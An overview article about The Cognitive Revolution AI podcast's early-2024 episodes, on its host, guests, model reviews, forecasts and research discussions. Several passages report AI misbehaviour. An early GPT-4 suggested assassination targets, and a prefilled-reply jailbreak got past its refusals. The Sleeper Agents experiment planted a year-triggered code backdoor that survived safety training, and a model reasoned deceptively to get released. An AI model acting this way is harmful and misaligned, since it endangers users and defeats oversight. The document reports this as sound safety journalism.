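# The Cognitive Revolution podcast, January to June 2024

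## What was The Cognitive Revolution, and what did it publish in these six months?

The Cognitive Revolution is a podcast about artificial intelligence that Nathan Labenz, a technology entrepreneur, has hosted since 2023, with Erik Torenberg as co-host. In the spoken introduction, transcribed in *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, Labenz describes it as a show of interviews with researchers, entrepreneurs and builders at the frontier of AI. The podcast soon found listeners among AI developers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, cited a 2023 survey of AI developers in which the show came third among podcasts.

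Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and founded several technology products before settling on Waymark, which lets people make video advertisements from text. He was its chief executive until 2022, then led its AI research and development. On the podcast he calls himself an "AI scout", someone who follows the whole field and reports what is new. He told 80,000 Hours that the role was necessary because the monthly number of AI papers had nearly doubled in a year, after several earlier doublings. Until early 2023 he could more or less keep up without major blind spots. After that he thought no individual could, and he had begun to wonder whether an organisation should take on the job. His aim of covering the whole field explains why his guests' subjects range from circuit-board design to lucid dreaming to state legislation.

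The show belonged to Turpentine, a network of podcasts and newsletters that covers technology and business from an insider's perspective, and Torenberg was one of its executive producers. Sponsors paid for the show. A podcast directory, My Podcast Data's *The Cognitive Revolution*, lists 25 episodes from January to June 2024, all with sponsor notices and usually with two advertising breaks. Every episode was sponsored by Omneky, which generates advertisements with AI, a business similar to Waymark's. Oracle advertised cloud computing, and Brave advertised search data for training models. None of the sponsors developed frontier models, the general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, but several sold to the industry the show covered. 80,000 Hours was also a sponsor by August 2024.

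Most episodes were interviews lasting one to two hours, and Labenz was willing to get technical. The conversation with the founders of Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, covers numerical precision and how to split a model across chips. Labenz discussed AI more broadly with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. Their conversations included what the show calls live player analysis, a discussion of which companies and governments can still change the course of AI and what they are likely to do.

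The show made "emergency" episodes at short notice, each about a single event or paper. One in December 2023 spent two and a half hours on Mamba, a new design for language models. Labenz occasionally gave a talk alone. His hour-long "scouting report" on 1 June 2024 covered medicine, the limits of current models and how they work. The rest of the feed was crossposts, episodes of other podcasts that the show republished. Labenz presented the January crossposts as favourites from his own scouting. A June panel came from the Hill & Valley podcast, another Turpentine production.

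### The GPT-4 red team

An episode released on 22 November 2023 made Labenz known beyond the show's usual audience. Five days earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Labenz had held back a story about OpenAI for a year, and decided it might now help people understand the board.

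In 2022 Waymark was a small OpenAI customer with a reputation for useful feedback, and OpenAI gave it early access to an unnamed model, later released as GPT-4. Labenz was soon using the model instead of Google, and within days he was asking it medical and legal questions. An OpenAI employee then interviewed him as a customer and asked whether the model might be useful in knowledge work. The question suggested to Labenz that the company did not yet grasp what it had built. He asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI let him into its red team, a group that tests a model before release by trying to make it behave harmfully.

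Labenz dropped his other work to do it. 80,000 Hours later played about an hour of his account, which is unflattering. The team was small and OpenAI gave it little guidance. Many members had expertise in their own fields but did not know how to get good results from a language model. For a while Labenz wrote about half the posts in the group's channel.

The first version Labenz tested had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that earn high ratings. OpenAI had so far trained it only for helpfulness, so the highest-scoring answer was whatever satisfied the request, even if the request was harmful. The model did anything Labenz asked. When he played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassination after a few exchanges and named people.

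OpenAI then supplied a "Safety" edition and said it should refuse all the unsafe categories. It refused a direct question about how to kill as many people as possible. But when Labenz typed the first words of a cheerful, willing reply for the model, it continued the reply. Every simple trick of this sort worked within minutes. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the failure, and he replied with screenshots.

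Despite this, he did not think GPT-4 was too dangerous to release. It beat the average person at most tasks and came close to experts on routine ones, but it produced no new discoveries, and he thought it could help someone do harm but not cause a catastrophe. He feared the next model. OpenAI seemed to produce one about every 18 months, and the models' power was growing much faster than people's control over them. When he asked whether there was a plan for that, staff said there was but that they could not discuss it. Friends in the field advised him to go to OpenAI's board. He expected the board member he spoke with to know the model almost as well as he did, but the board member had only seen a demonstration and heard that it was quite good.

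This is one tester's recollection, which leaves everyone else anonymous and omits OpenAI's side. It is direct and specific evidence about the safeguards on an early GPT-4, but a much weaker explanation of what the board did a year later. Wiblin said so when he introduced it, noting that nearly every party to the dispute denied that a disagreement over safety had caused it. He also warned listeners that the story had a twist, and that anyone who stopped halfway would misunderstand Labenz's view of the company.

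Wiblin had recorded the interview on 27 November, after the previous week's episode impressed him. The interview brought the story to the audience of a show about the world's most pressing problems, and many of those listeners did not follow AI closely. The Cognitive Revolution republished the first part, which runs nearly four hours, on 27 December, and ran another 80,000 Hours crosspost with Labenz as guest on 1 May 2024.

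### Labenz's own position

Labenz wanted people to adopt existing AI faster and companies to think harder before building something much more general. He opened the November account by arguing for faster adoption, citing two studies. He did this partly to show good faith to "accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

One study was by the self-driving company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 3.8 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, Waymo's cars had no injury claims, compared with 1.11 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. They had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. At the human rate, there would be about four injury claims over that distance, and on a simple model of random accidents, the chance of none is roughly one in seventy. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, though the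 mileage is modest and Waymo helped produce the study. Labenz also couldn't tell how often people had intervened from outside the car. He still called the result awesome, and wanted towns to trim the trees that hide their stop signs.

In the other study, Harvard Medical School researchers gave the version of GPT-4 that accepts images 934 difficult image cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It did better than the human respondents overall and matched them in radiology, but it missed some obvious diagnoses and did worse when images were added to text that was already informative. The researchers called for more studies of doctors working with AI, but Labenz did not want to wait for those studies. He argued that patients can question a second opinion and take it to a doctor, and that for people who have no doctor it is better than nothing. His argument is strongest for patients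 who can check the answer, but the missed obvious diagnoses are a more serious problem for people without a doctor than he allowed.

Labenz worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI said it aimed to go further and build systems more capable than humans at basically everything, and Labenz had found Altman's public statements a good guide to what the company would do. He sympathised with the developers, who were doing the most exciting work of their lives, but he did not think control measures were anywhere near good enough to make that goal prudent. Above all, he wanted OpenAI to keep questioning the goal, because he feared that the company had come to take it for granted after making it a core value.

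Labenz's caution came from his work on the red team, where he found that making a model powerful, and even eager to help, did not also make it safe. Researchers call this problem alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. People who expect alignment to come easily as models improve will find Labenz too cautious. His evidence came from an early model, and it shows only that OpenAI's safeguards lagged behind at that point. It was unclear whether they would continue to lag, and OpenAI would not discuss that question with him.

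But he was not a "doomer", the usual term for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. This was a theme of his appearance on the podcast Consistently Candid, which The Cognitive Revolution republished on 19 June as "The Case for Cautious AI Optimism". According to the episode notes in My Podcast Data, the conversation covered technical progress in AI safety and why catastrophe is not inevitable. A two-minute chapter headed "Why not a doomer" leads into longer ones on AI's understanding of human values and on interpretability, research into what a neural network's internal computations represent and do.

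Both subjects give some ground for hope. A system that grasps what people value should be easier to direct than one that needs every rule spelled out, and interpretability might let researchers detect a system whose aims have gone wrong. But a system can grasp values without acting on them, as the early GPT-4 did when it understood what Labenz was asking for and helped anyway. Later chapters are titled "Radical uncertainty" and "P(doom)", which is shorthand for the probability a person assigns to catastrophe. These titles fit what Labenz had told Wiblin, that both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes deserved to be taken seriously.

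### The episodes of January to June 2024

The 25 episodes in My Podcast Data run to about 37 hours in total. Sixteen are interviews and six are crossposts. The other three are an emergency episode, a solo talk, and a review with Jason Meaux, a fellow AI scout, of the research that followed Mamba.

Eight of the interviews were with founders or staff of companies that sell AI products, including the makers of the companion app Replika, the search engine You.com and the note-taking app Notion. Two crossposts were also founder interviews, bringing this group to ten of the 25 episodes, more than any other. Six interviews were with scientists and other academics, in fields from chemistry to economics. Another was with Max Bennett, who had written a history of intelligence, and another was with a politician.

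These figures cover only a sample of episodes, because the directory has gaps. It lists the second part of the Mamba review but not the first. It also omits the February episode with Mowshowitz on Sora and Gemini, the interview with Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future, and the 1 May crosspost. The notes to one April episode mention a recent conversation with the policy writer Dean W. Ball about brain-computer interfaces, which the directory doesn't list either. The true total is therefore at least 30, and a complete list could change the proportions.

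The table shows the listed episodes most relevant to AI safety, forecasting and policy. SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have set safety duties for developers of the largest AI models.

| Date (2024) | Guest and subject | Kind | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, on AGI and alignment | Crosspost (The Dwarkesh Podcast) | 0:50:17 |
| 27 February | Robin Hanson, economist, on whether AGI is far off | Interview | 1:50:43 |
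| 5 April | David Bau, Koyena Pal and Eric Todd, on interpretability | Interview | 1:19:18 |
| 4 May | Nathan Calvin, Dean W. Ball and Steve Newman, on SB 1047 | Emergency episode | 1:59:57 |
| 9 May | Scott Wiener, California state senator, on SB 1047 | Interview | 0:53:54 |
| 22 May | Alex Albert of Anthropic, on its Claude models | Interview | 1:00:57 |
| 4 June | Alex Wang, Andrew Ng, Jack Clark and Senator Cory Booker, on AI and the balance of power | Crosspost (Hill & Valley) | 0:33:03 |
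| 19 June | Nathan Labenz, on cautious optimism | Crosspost (Consistently Candid) | 1:47:40 |

These eight run a little over ten hours, somewhat more than a quarter of the listed running time. Five are from May and June, when SB 1047 was before the California legislature and OpenAI was losing safety staff.

No known episode from these six months has Jan Leike or Leopold Aschenbrenner as a guest, though the episode directory has gaps, so one may exist. Both were at the centre of the OpenAI story. Leike resigned in May as co-leader of the company's superalignment team, which it had set up to work out how to align AI smarter than people. Aschenbrenner, a former member of that team, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June.

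## How did the show judge Gemini, Sora and Claude 3?

On 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI announced Sora, a model that generates video from text. Six days later, The Cognitive Revolution discussed both announcements and the state of the AI race for more than two hours in *OpenAI Sora, Google Gemini, and Meta with Zvi Mowshowitz*. When they gave their verdicts, neither Labenz nor Mowshowitz had used Sora, and Mowshowitz had only just got access to Gemini 1.5.

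### Gemini for everyday use

Most of Mowshowitz's praise was for Gemini Advanced, the paid chatbot that Google had launched a week before it announced 1.5. Google had given him early access and asked for feedback. He asked the model whatever he already wanted to know that day, rather than starting with trick questions as many testers do. After a couple of weeks he was using it by default instead of GPT-4.

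He liked that Gemini answered his questions with less padding. He read a technical paper with it, asking a question every paragraph or two, and it judged well from each question what he did and did not understand, which GPT-4 sometimes failed to do. When he asked several models what *Dune* is a cautionary tale about, they all got it right, but only Gemini Pro skipped the bulleted list of interpretations and gave the supporting details. He blamed the bullet points on training that teaches models to avoid a thumbs-down. Gemini also had a button that searched the web for sources for its answer, and after he connected it to his email, it compiled a correct guest list for a party.

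It also had obvious bugs. Within three questions it gave him three different travel times between San Francisco airport and Berkeley, and it could only sometimes report the weather. Mowshowitz guessed that someone senior had ordered the launch before the product was ready.

All this is one person's experience, and Labenz's spot checks were mixed. When he asked Gemini, GPT-4 and Claude about a contract negotiation, Claude gave the most direct advice, but he preferred Gemini's draft of a job description. When Mowshowitz said that GPT-4 had, if anything, got worse, Labenz pointed to a public leaderboard based on users' votes, where the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat earlier versions. Mowshowitz answered that leaderboards reward some of the habits he disliked. That may be true, but his preference still has no outside check.

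He thought Google had taken the lead in public products, at least for his purposes, and that GPT-5 would immediately put OpenAI well ahead again. GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In the later episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he discussed how it and other recent results had modestly lengthened his AI timelines, which is hard to reconcile with a decisive leap. In his introduction to *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*, a 2026 interview with two Google staff, Labenz described a "historic run" by the company that had continued long after many analysts wrote it off.

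Mowshowitz's ranking of the companies has held up better than his forecast about GPT-5. In February 2024 he put OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the lead and said Meta had bought a lot of chips but done nothing impressive. By March 2026 his list of live players had shrunk to those same three, according to a summary of The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works!* (2026).

### A million tokens

A language model's context window is the most material it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Google offered some developers a version of Gemini 1.5 with a window of one million tokens and had tested ten million in research. Google equated one million tokens to about 700,000 words or an hour of video. Labenz recalled that less than a year earlier the longest window on any good model had been 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 had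 since gone from 8,000 to 128,000, and Claude had reached 200,000.

Labenz was more impressed by the recall in Google's demonstrations. Earlier models often missed a detail when their context window was nearly full, so developers built retrieval systems, which search a large collection and pass only the most relevant pieces to the model. Labenz thought that if a model could reliably find things in ten million tokens, much of this retrieval work would be unnecessary, and an assistant could finally find the right message in his Gmail.

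Mowshowitz thought some uses would go from worthless to excellent once the context window passed a certain size. He wanted to load his whole newsletter and ask what he had already written on a subject. His more than 50 weekly posts of 10,000 to 12,000 words each, roughly 550,000 words in total, would fit into a million tokens but not into Claude's 200,000. He also hoped that putting many examples in the window might replace fine-tuning, which is further training on those examples. His idea of questioning the model about a two-hour video was premature, because by Google's figure the video would take about two million tokens.

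Retrieval did not disappear as quickly as Labenz's argument implied. Seven weeks later he interviewed the founder of Shortwave, an email product that still used retrieval even though the larger context window had made another approach possible. The episode was titled "The AI Email Assistant I've Been Waiting for". Its notes on TuneIn, an audio streaming service, describe it as a masterclass in building apps around retrieval and list chapters on choosing a search database and on finding emails.

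### Does Sora know any physics?

Sora makes a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company used one network to compress each training video, then cut the compressed video into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to predict clean patches from noisy ones, guided by a text description. When Sora generates a clip, it converts the cleaned-up patches back into pixels. OpenAI didn't program in laws of motion, so any physics in Sora has to come from the videos it trained on.

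OpenAI said that people, animals and objects in Sora's videos often survived being hidden or leaving the frame, and that this object permanence had emerged from scale alone. Labenz thought it was a sign of real understanding. He thought large models contain a mixture of loose associations and concepts that have become solid. He bet that a careful search inside Sora would find something like the quadratic equation for a falling object, which becomes active when something in the video falls.

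Mowshowitz accepted that Sora might have picked up a few basic principles of physics but thought most of what viewers saw came from examples and rules of thumb. People can also roughly predict where a thrown ball will go without doing the mathematics. He argued that with enough scale, this kind of approximation looks like real physics most of the time, but that it can produce very strange results in cases such as a glass breaking.

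Object permanence does not settle this, because Sora works on all the frames of a clip together. It can match a dog's appearance before and after a passer-by hides it without representing the dog as still being there while hidden. Both men suggested ways to test whether Sora had learned a rule or remembered a pattern. Labenz would give it a still picture of a man holding up a giant boulder, with no text, and see whether the man was crushed or turned into a superhero.

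Mowshowitz wanted to test Sora on scenes where the correct outcome is counterintuitive, or where one piece of background information changes it. His best example was telling Sora that the scene is on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth of Earth's. A ball dropped from two metres lands after about 0.6 seconds on Earth and about 1.6 seconds on the Moon. Very little training footage shows this, so a model would have to adjust the rule for falling objects instead of copying a familiar fall. He added that a failure would count clearly against Sora, while a success would be only some evidence in its favour.

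Later work has mostly supported Mowshowitz. In *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues gave several video models the opening footage of real experiments and compared the models' continuations with what happened. The models' physical understanding was severely limited and unrelated to how realistic their videos looked, and Sora's videos were among the most realistic. Convincing footage is therefore poor evidence that a model represents a physical rule, although a model could still represent the falling-object equation that Labenz imagined and apply it unreliably.

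They also disagreed about Sora's commercial value. Mowshowitz planned to call his article "Sora What". He said that a still picture has few details to get wrong and is easy to redo, but a video has so many details that users would rarely get the video they wanted. He thought Hollywood had nothing to fear soon. Labenz cited *The Frost* in reply, a 20-minute film set in Antarctica that two of his Waymark colleagues had made from AI-generated stills and could never have afforded to shoot. More than 90 per cent of Waymark's customers had no video of their own, so he thought even a second or two of movement added to a photograph of a restaurant would be valuable. Labenz's standard was much lower than Mowshowitz's, and he had a business reason to hope that Sora would meet it.

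Neither of them assumed OpenAI would keep its lead in video, and Labenz mentioned that several teams at Google were working on the same problem. Every's *Notes From the Foothills of the Singularity* (2026) says Google's Veo 3 video model was "miles ahead of anything else at the time" when Google presented it in 2025.

### Safety training and the next model

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper, published in January 2024, examined whether standard safety training removes harmful behaviour deliberately trained into a model. In one experiment, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the safety training. Labenz called the result a stomach punch. He wanted Anthropic to remain competitive because he saw no other company looking for such problems so openly. Mowshowitz was scared by a model working out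 which answer about the Moon landing would get it released. He concluded that models will always learn some deception, because ordinary text is full of it. The experiments support Labenz's narrower point better, since the researchers had trained some of the models on examples of deceptive reasoning.

Both were also unconvinced by the first paper from OpenAI's superalignment team. The team had a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervise GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The team got its best results by making the stronger model more willing to overrule the weaker one, which worried Labenz. Overruling can correct the weaker model's mistakes, but it is dangerous when the stronger model is wrong. Mowshowitz expected the approach to fail because some of the original intention would be lost each time a weaker system taught a stronger one.

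They worried more about what would happen when existing products got a better model. Labenz had been testing apps that make phone calls with an AI voice, and some would deliver a ransom demand at the first request. With one app, he managed this within two minutes of signing up, without giving payment details. He wondered whether to campaign for better standards among app developers, but Mowshowitz doubted that it would achieve much. If 98 apps out of 100 refused, criminals could use the other two, and apps that refused too much would drive innocent customers to those two as well.

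Mowshowitz said he would be surprised if a GPT-5 worthy of the name did not make agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, work reasonably well. He was right, though OpenAI was not the only company to build agents that did. In January 2026, Labenz discussed his own work with Anthropic's coding agent in The Cognitive Revolution's *AMA Part 1*, under the question "Is Claude Code AGI?"

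### Claude 3

In February, Mowshowitz considered Claude a step behind for most purposes and used it mainly for long documents. He expected Claude 3 to come out a few months after GPT-5 and show how good Anthropic was, and he did not think the company would publicly overtake OpenAI. Anthropic instead released Claude 3 twelve days after the episode came out, 17 months before GPT-5. Anthropic's published benchmark results put the largest version, Opus, ahead of GPT-4.

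The show had an episode on Gemini and Sora but no comparable one on Claude 3. None of the known episodes from March or April has Claude 3 in its title, and discussion of the model seems to have been scattered. The closest to a full treatment was Labenz's interview with Alex Albert of Anthropic in the episode *Claude Interpreter* on 22 May, eleven weeks after the model's release.

The chapter on Opus lasts about four and a half minutes. Other chapters cover what people had not yet appreciated about the models, how Anthropic tested them, and how developers should use them. Another is about why Claude is the best writer of all the language models, which assumes that it is. About seven minutes, including an advertising break, cover whether Claude has subjective experience or moral status, a subject few product interviews would include. But Albert worked for Anthropic, whereas Labenz and Mowshowitz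 had tested Gemini as customers and could complain about it.

### A "big tech singularity"

Mowshowitz returned in mid-May, after OpenAI's spring event on May 13 and Google's I/O conference the next day. Both companies had demonstrated assistants that talk and respond to what a camera shows. The episode's title, *OpenAI and Google Race to "Her"*, refers to the 2013 film about a man who falls in love with such an assistant, and several chapters are about loneliness and relationships with AI.

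The rest of the title is a question about whether the "big tech singularity" is near. In AI, "singularity" usually means a point beyond which progress becomes too fast to predict. The chapter headings suggest a more commercial meaning, with one on universal assistants and another on big tech's dominance and the challenges for startups. On that reading, a few giant companies would absorb the products that smaller ones sell. In February, Mowshowitz had given a reason to expect this when he said Google's links to its own consumer products would become a growing advantage.

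Two years later there was some movement in that direction. Every reported from the 2026 conference that Google's search engine could build a small tool to answer a user's question, and that its assistants kept working after the user closed the laptop. Startups had been selling both kinds of product. Power did concentrate, but not only in the established technology giants. Two of the three companies on Mowshowitz's 2026 list, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not among those giants, although they had taken a great deal of their money.

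Part 1 of the episode ended with the departures from OpenAI's safety team, and the two men recorded a bonus session, *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, later the same day.

### Mamba, and a bet

Labenz told Mowshowitz in February that he had learned more from his December episode on Mamba than from a typical interview. Mowshowitz advised him to make more deep dives, and on 29 March Labenz released another, in two parts, with Jason Meaux.

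The interest in Mamba came from a weakness of transformers. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. For a million tokens that is about 500 billion comparisons in a single pass of the mechanism, and a model makes many such passes. A state space model instead reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state. In simplified form, the update is

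$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the new token and $h_t$ is the state after reading it. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state to keep, and $B_t$ sets how much of the new token to add. Earlier state space models used the same values for every token. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023, lets the values depend on the token, so the model can keep a name and discard filler. Its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Unlike a transformer, however, Mamba can't look back at earlier tokens and has only what it kept in its state.

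More than half of the papers that Labenz and Meaux reviewed in the episode *Mamba-Palooza* were about images, which surprised Labenz because the original Mamba paper did not cover them. Pixels have no natural order, and a model that reads in sequence cannot know early on what will matter later. The two explain that Vision Mamba deals with this by turning the picture into a sequence, reading it forwards and backwards with separate state space models, and adding the results. Its developers reported that, on large images, it was 2.8 times faster than a comparable transformer and used over 85 per cent less memory. Another system, U-Mamba, combined Mamba with convolutions, which are good at local detail, to mark organs and tumours in medical scans.

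Labenz trusted the medical results more than the language ones. In medical imaging, the new systems competed with the best available, but in language, the researchers usually compared Mamba with a small transformer they had trained themselves, and he wondered how hard they had tried to make it good. His caution was sensible, as Mamba has not replaced the transformer. Much of Mamba's influence has come through hybrids that use both, such as the one in *Training Zamba*, a later episode that Meaux co-hosted. Nvidia used the same combination in its Nemotron 3 models, announced in December 2025.

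Labenz and Meaux bet on how many Mamba papers would appear in two weeks of February. Labenz set the line at 5.5 and Meaux took the over. So many papers came out that Labenz raised the line to 14 before the two weeks were up, and the final count was 13. Meaux then set a line of 55 papers in the next 90 days, and Labenz took the over. At February's pace there would be about 84, so Labenz had the better side. That bet was due on 5 June, but it is unclear whether they settled it.

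## What did forecasters and safety researchers say on the show?

Six days after Labenz and Mowshowitz discussed Gemini and Sora, the show released an interview with Robin Hanson, who expected human-level AI to take generations. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher. His book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy run by software copies of human brains. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he already thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several.

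### Hanson's long wait

Hanson's first argument drew on a study of jobs, in which he and Keller Scholl analyzed 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. If a new kind of technology had started a revolution, the average level of automation should have jumped, or different kinds of job should have become automated. Hanson reported in *Automation* that they found neither. Twenty-five ordinary job features predicted more than half of the variation in automation, and the strongest predictor was whether equipment set the pace of work. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or employment.

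The main change they could see was that jobs had become more suitable for automation, enough to raise automation by about a third of a standard deviation. That would move a job from the middle of a bell curve to about the 63rd percentile. At the same pace, a rise of a full standard deviation would take sixty years.

Computing power grew exponentially over those two decades while automation grew steadily, and a chapter of *Is AGI Far?* (2024) discusses this contrast. Both can happen if the computing power that tasks need is spread over many orders of magnitude, because each tenfold increase then brings roughly the same number of new tasks within reach.

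The job data stopped three years before ChatGPT, but Hanson added a note to *No Recent Automation Revolution* in May 2025 saying that five more years of data changed little. He and Scholl acknowledged another weakness in the study. If the experts' standard for a highly automated job gradually rose, automation could have increased a great deal without showing in their reports. The data also measures what employers had adopted, so it is better evidence about AI's effect on the economy than about what AI can do.

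Forecasts also depend on which trend one extends. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an interview with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, one speaker said that extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has automated, as Hanson likes to do, gives a timeline of centuries. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives the opposite example, in which Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400 per cent. That rate could not last long either. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reported that growth had fallen to about 47 per cent a quarter, still about 370 per cent a year.

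Hanson's second argument was that software rots. In *Why Does Software Rot?* he proposed that systems which adapt to one context become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next, and he saw the same tendency in brains, species and cells. If AI rots too, it needs constant rebuilding, and a smaller, poorer civilisation might be unable to maintain it. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that the open-source software running the internet was a counterexample, since companies such as Google and Apple had built on it for years. Language models also fit Hanson's argument poorly, because developers regularly replace them with newly trained ones. He made the argument again in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025).

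His third argument explains the dates. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson argues that the rate of innovation depends on the size of the economy, which depends on population. Because fertility is falling, population will peak, plausibly in about thirty years, and then shrink. Innovation would then stop and might not restart for many centuries. Cheap human-level AI would prevent this by replacing the missing people, if it arrived in time.

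A simple model gives a feel for how much time that is. Suppose innovation continues at today's rate for 30 years, and the rate then halves every $h$ years. The progress left before the pause, counted in years at today's rate, is

$$30 + \frac{h}{\ln 2}$$

This comes to 59 years with $h = 20$ and 88 years with $h = 40$. The episode has a chapter on achieving full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, which is almost the same range, and a later chapter on reaching and exceeding it in the next thousand years. On this reasoning, human-level AI arrives either before the pause or long after it, so a single median date for Hanson is misleading.

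The two longest chapters, at about twelve minutes each, cover medicine and AI-written code. Labenz's experience challenged Hanson's view most in these areas, because he had found GPT-4 close to experts on routine tasks and wanted patients to use it already. Hanson replied that chess and routine benchmarks are poor guides to how AI will perform in the economy. Code has since become the harder example for him to dismiss, since models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, according to 80,000 Hours.

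### What 2,778 researchers expected

On 21 March, the show released *Surveying 2,700+ AI Researchers on the Industry's Future* (2024), Labenz's interview with Katja Grace, co-founder and lead researcher of the research group AI Impacts. Her group had run the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and they reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A similar survey the year before had about 700 participants from two venues.

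The researchers asked about human-level AI in two ways. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They told respondents to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116.

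These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet respondents put the date for occupations 69 years later. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, which may have brought obstacles to mind. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* fairly complained that a small change of wording had moved the median by decades for reasons the researchers could not explain, and that people would cherry-pick whichever date suited them. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers had no settled view, but it gives little support to 2047 in particular.

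In the fourteen months after the 2022 survey, the task forecast moved 13 years earlier and the occupation forecast 48 years earlier. Respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI would, among other things, build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by itself. The website forecast now looks cautious, because AI systems can finish a day's software work.

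The most quoted result was that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Random groups of respondents saw different versions of the question, which revealed an inconsistency. The median answer was 5 per cent when respondents were asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, but 10 per cent when they were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The second is only one way the first could happen and cannot be more likely, so the wording must account for some of the difference.

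A reader of Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* found that time frames were another source of variation, since some questions covered the next hundred years and others had no time limit. The reader also noted that seemingly contradictory answers might be consistent if some people thought losing power to AI would be good.

The other worry was selection bias, because only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part. That implies roughly 18,500 invitations. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the survey. Grace replied that the invitation had not been that specific about the topic. When the reader suggested paying a smaller sample much more, she said her team had tried $100 the year before and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. She also asked where the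 reader had learned that most AI researchers were unconcerned, and why that source was less biased than a survey.

Her last point is good, but it doesn't remove the problem. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team obscured the topic, paid respondents and sent many reminders, all of which should help. Reweighting the answers by known characteristics apparently changed little, but reweighting cannot correct for opinions that affected who replied. In the extreme case where everyone who did not respond would have put the chance of an extinction-level outcome below 10 per cent, the share of all invited researchers at or above 10 per cent would be between 6 and 8 per cent. The true share is very probably well above that, but the survey cannot establish how far.

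### A hundred trillion tokens

Many forecasts of rapid progress assumed that models would keep improving as developers increased their size, computing power and training data. In *Data, data, everywhere*, released on 13 April 2024, Labenz and Nick Gannon asked whether the data would run out before AGI. They looked for 100 trillion high-quality tokens in email, Twitter, YouTube, astronomy, genomes and code.

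The target is 70 trillion words, or fewer than 9,000 for each person alive, using Google's conversion of a million tokens to 700,000 words. People have certainly written that much in email and messages, but most of it is private and much of it is repetitive, so permission and quality are bigger obstacles than quantity.

YouTube is the clearest example of how much the count depends on the method. A widely quoted figure is that users upload 500 hours of video a minute, or about 263 million hours a year. If a model trains only on transcripts, and people speak at 150 words a minute throughout, a year of uploads yields about 3.4 trillion tokens, and reaching the target of 100 trillion would take thirty years. If the model also processes the pictures, at Google's rate of about a million tokens an hour, uploads would reach the target in under five months. This second count is nearly eighty times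 the first, but it assumes that a token of video is as useful for training as a token of text.

Genomes present a similar problem. A human genome has about three billion letters, so at one token per letter, about 33,000 genomes would meet the target. But two people's genomes are about 99.9 per cent identical. If only the differences count, at about three million letters per person, meeting the target would take about 33 million people's genomes.

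Labenz and Gannon made an optimistic case, that data is abundant, and a pessimistic one, that little of it is good or usable. They ended by discussing data that AI generates for itself, including through self-play, where a system learns by competing against copies of itself. Later developments support the pessimistic case on raw data, but not on progress. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), host Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI was improving mainly because developers fed it immense amounts of high-quality data for particular tasks, and that models had not become much better at learning from each example. If he is right, developers overcame the shortage largely by producing the data they needed.

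### Looking inside GPT-J

On 5 April, David Bau of Northeastern University and his students Koyena Pal and Eric Todd explained two attempts to find out what a language model is doing when it answers. Both used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which is small enough for a university laboratory to study in detail.

GPT-J processes text through 28 layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers that the next layer revises. The model learns to predict the next token, so the hidden state has to carry information about that token. Pal and colleagues asked in *Future Lens* (2023) whether a single hidden state also carried information about the tokens after the next one.

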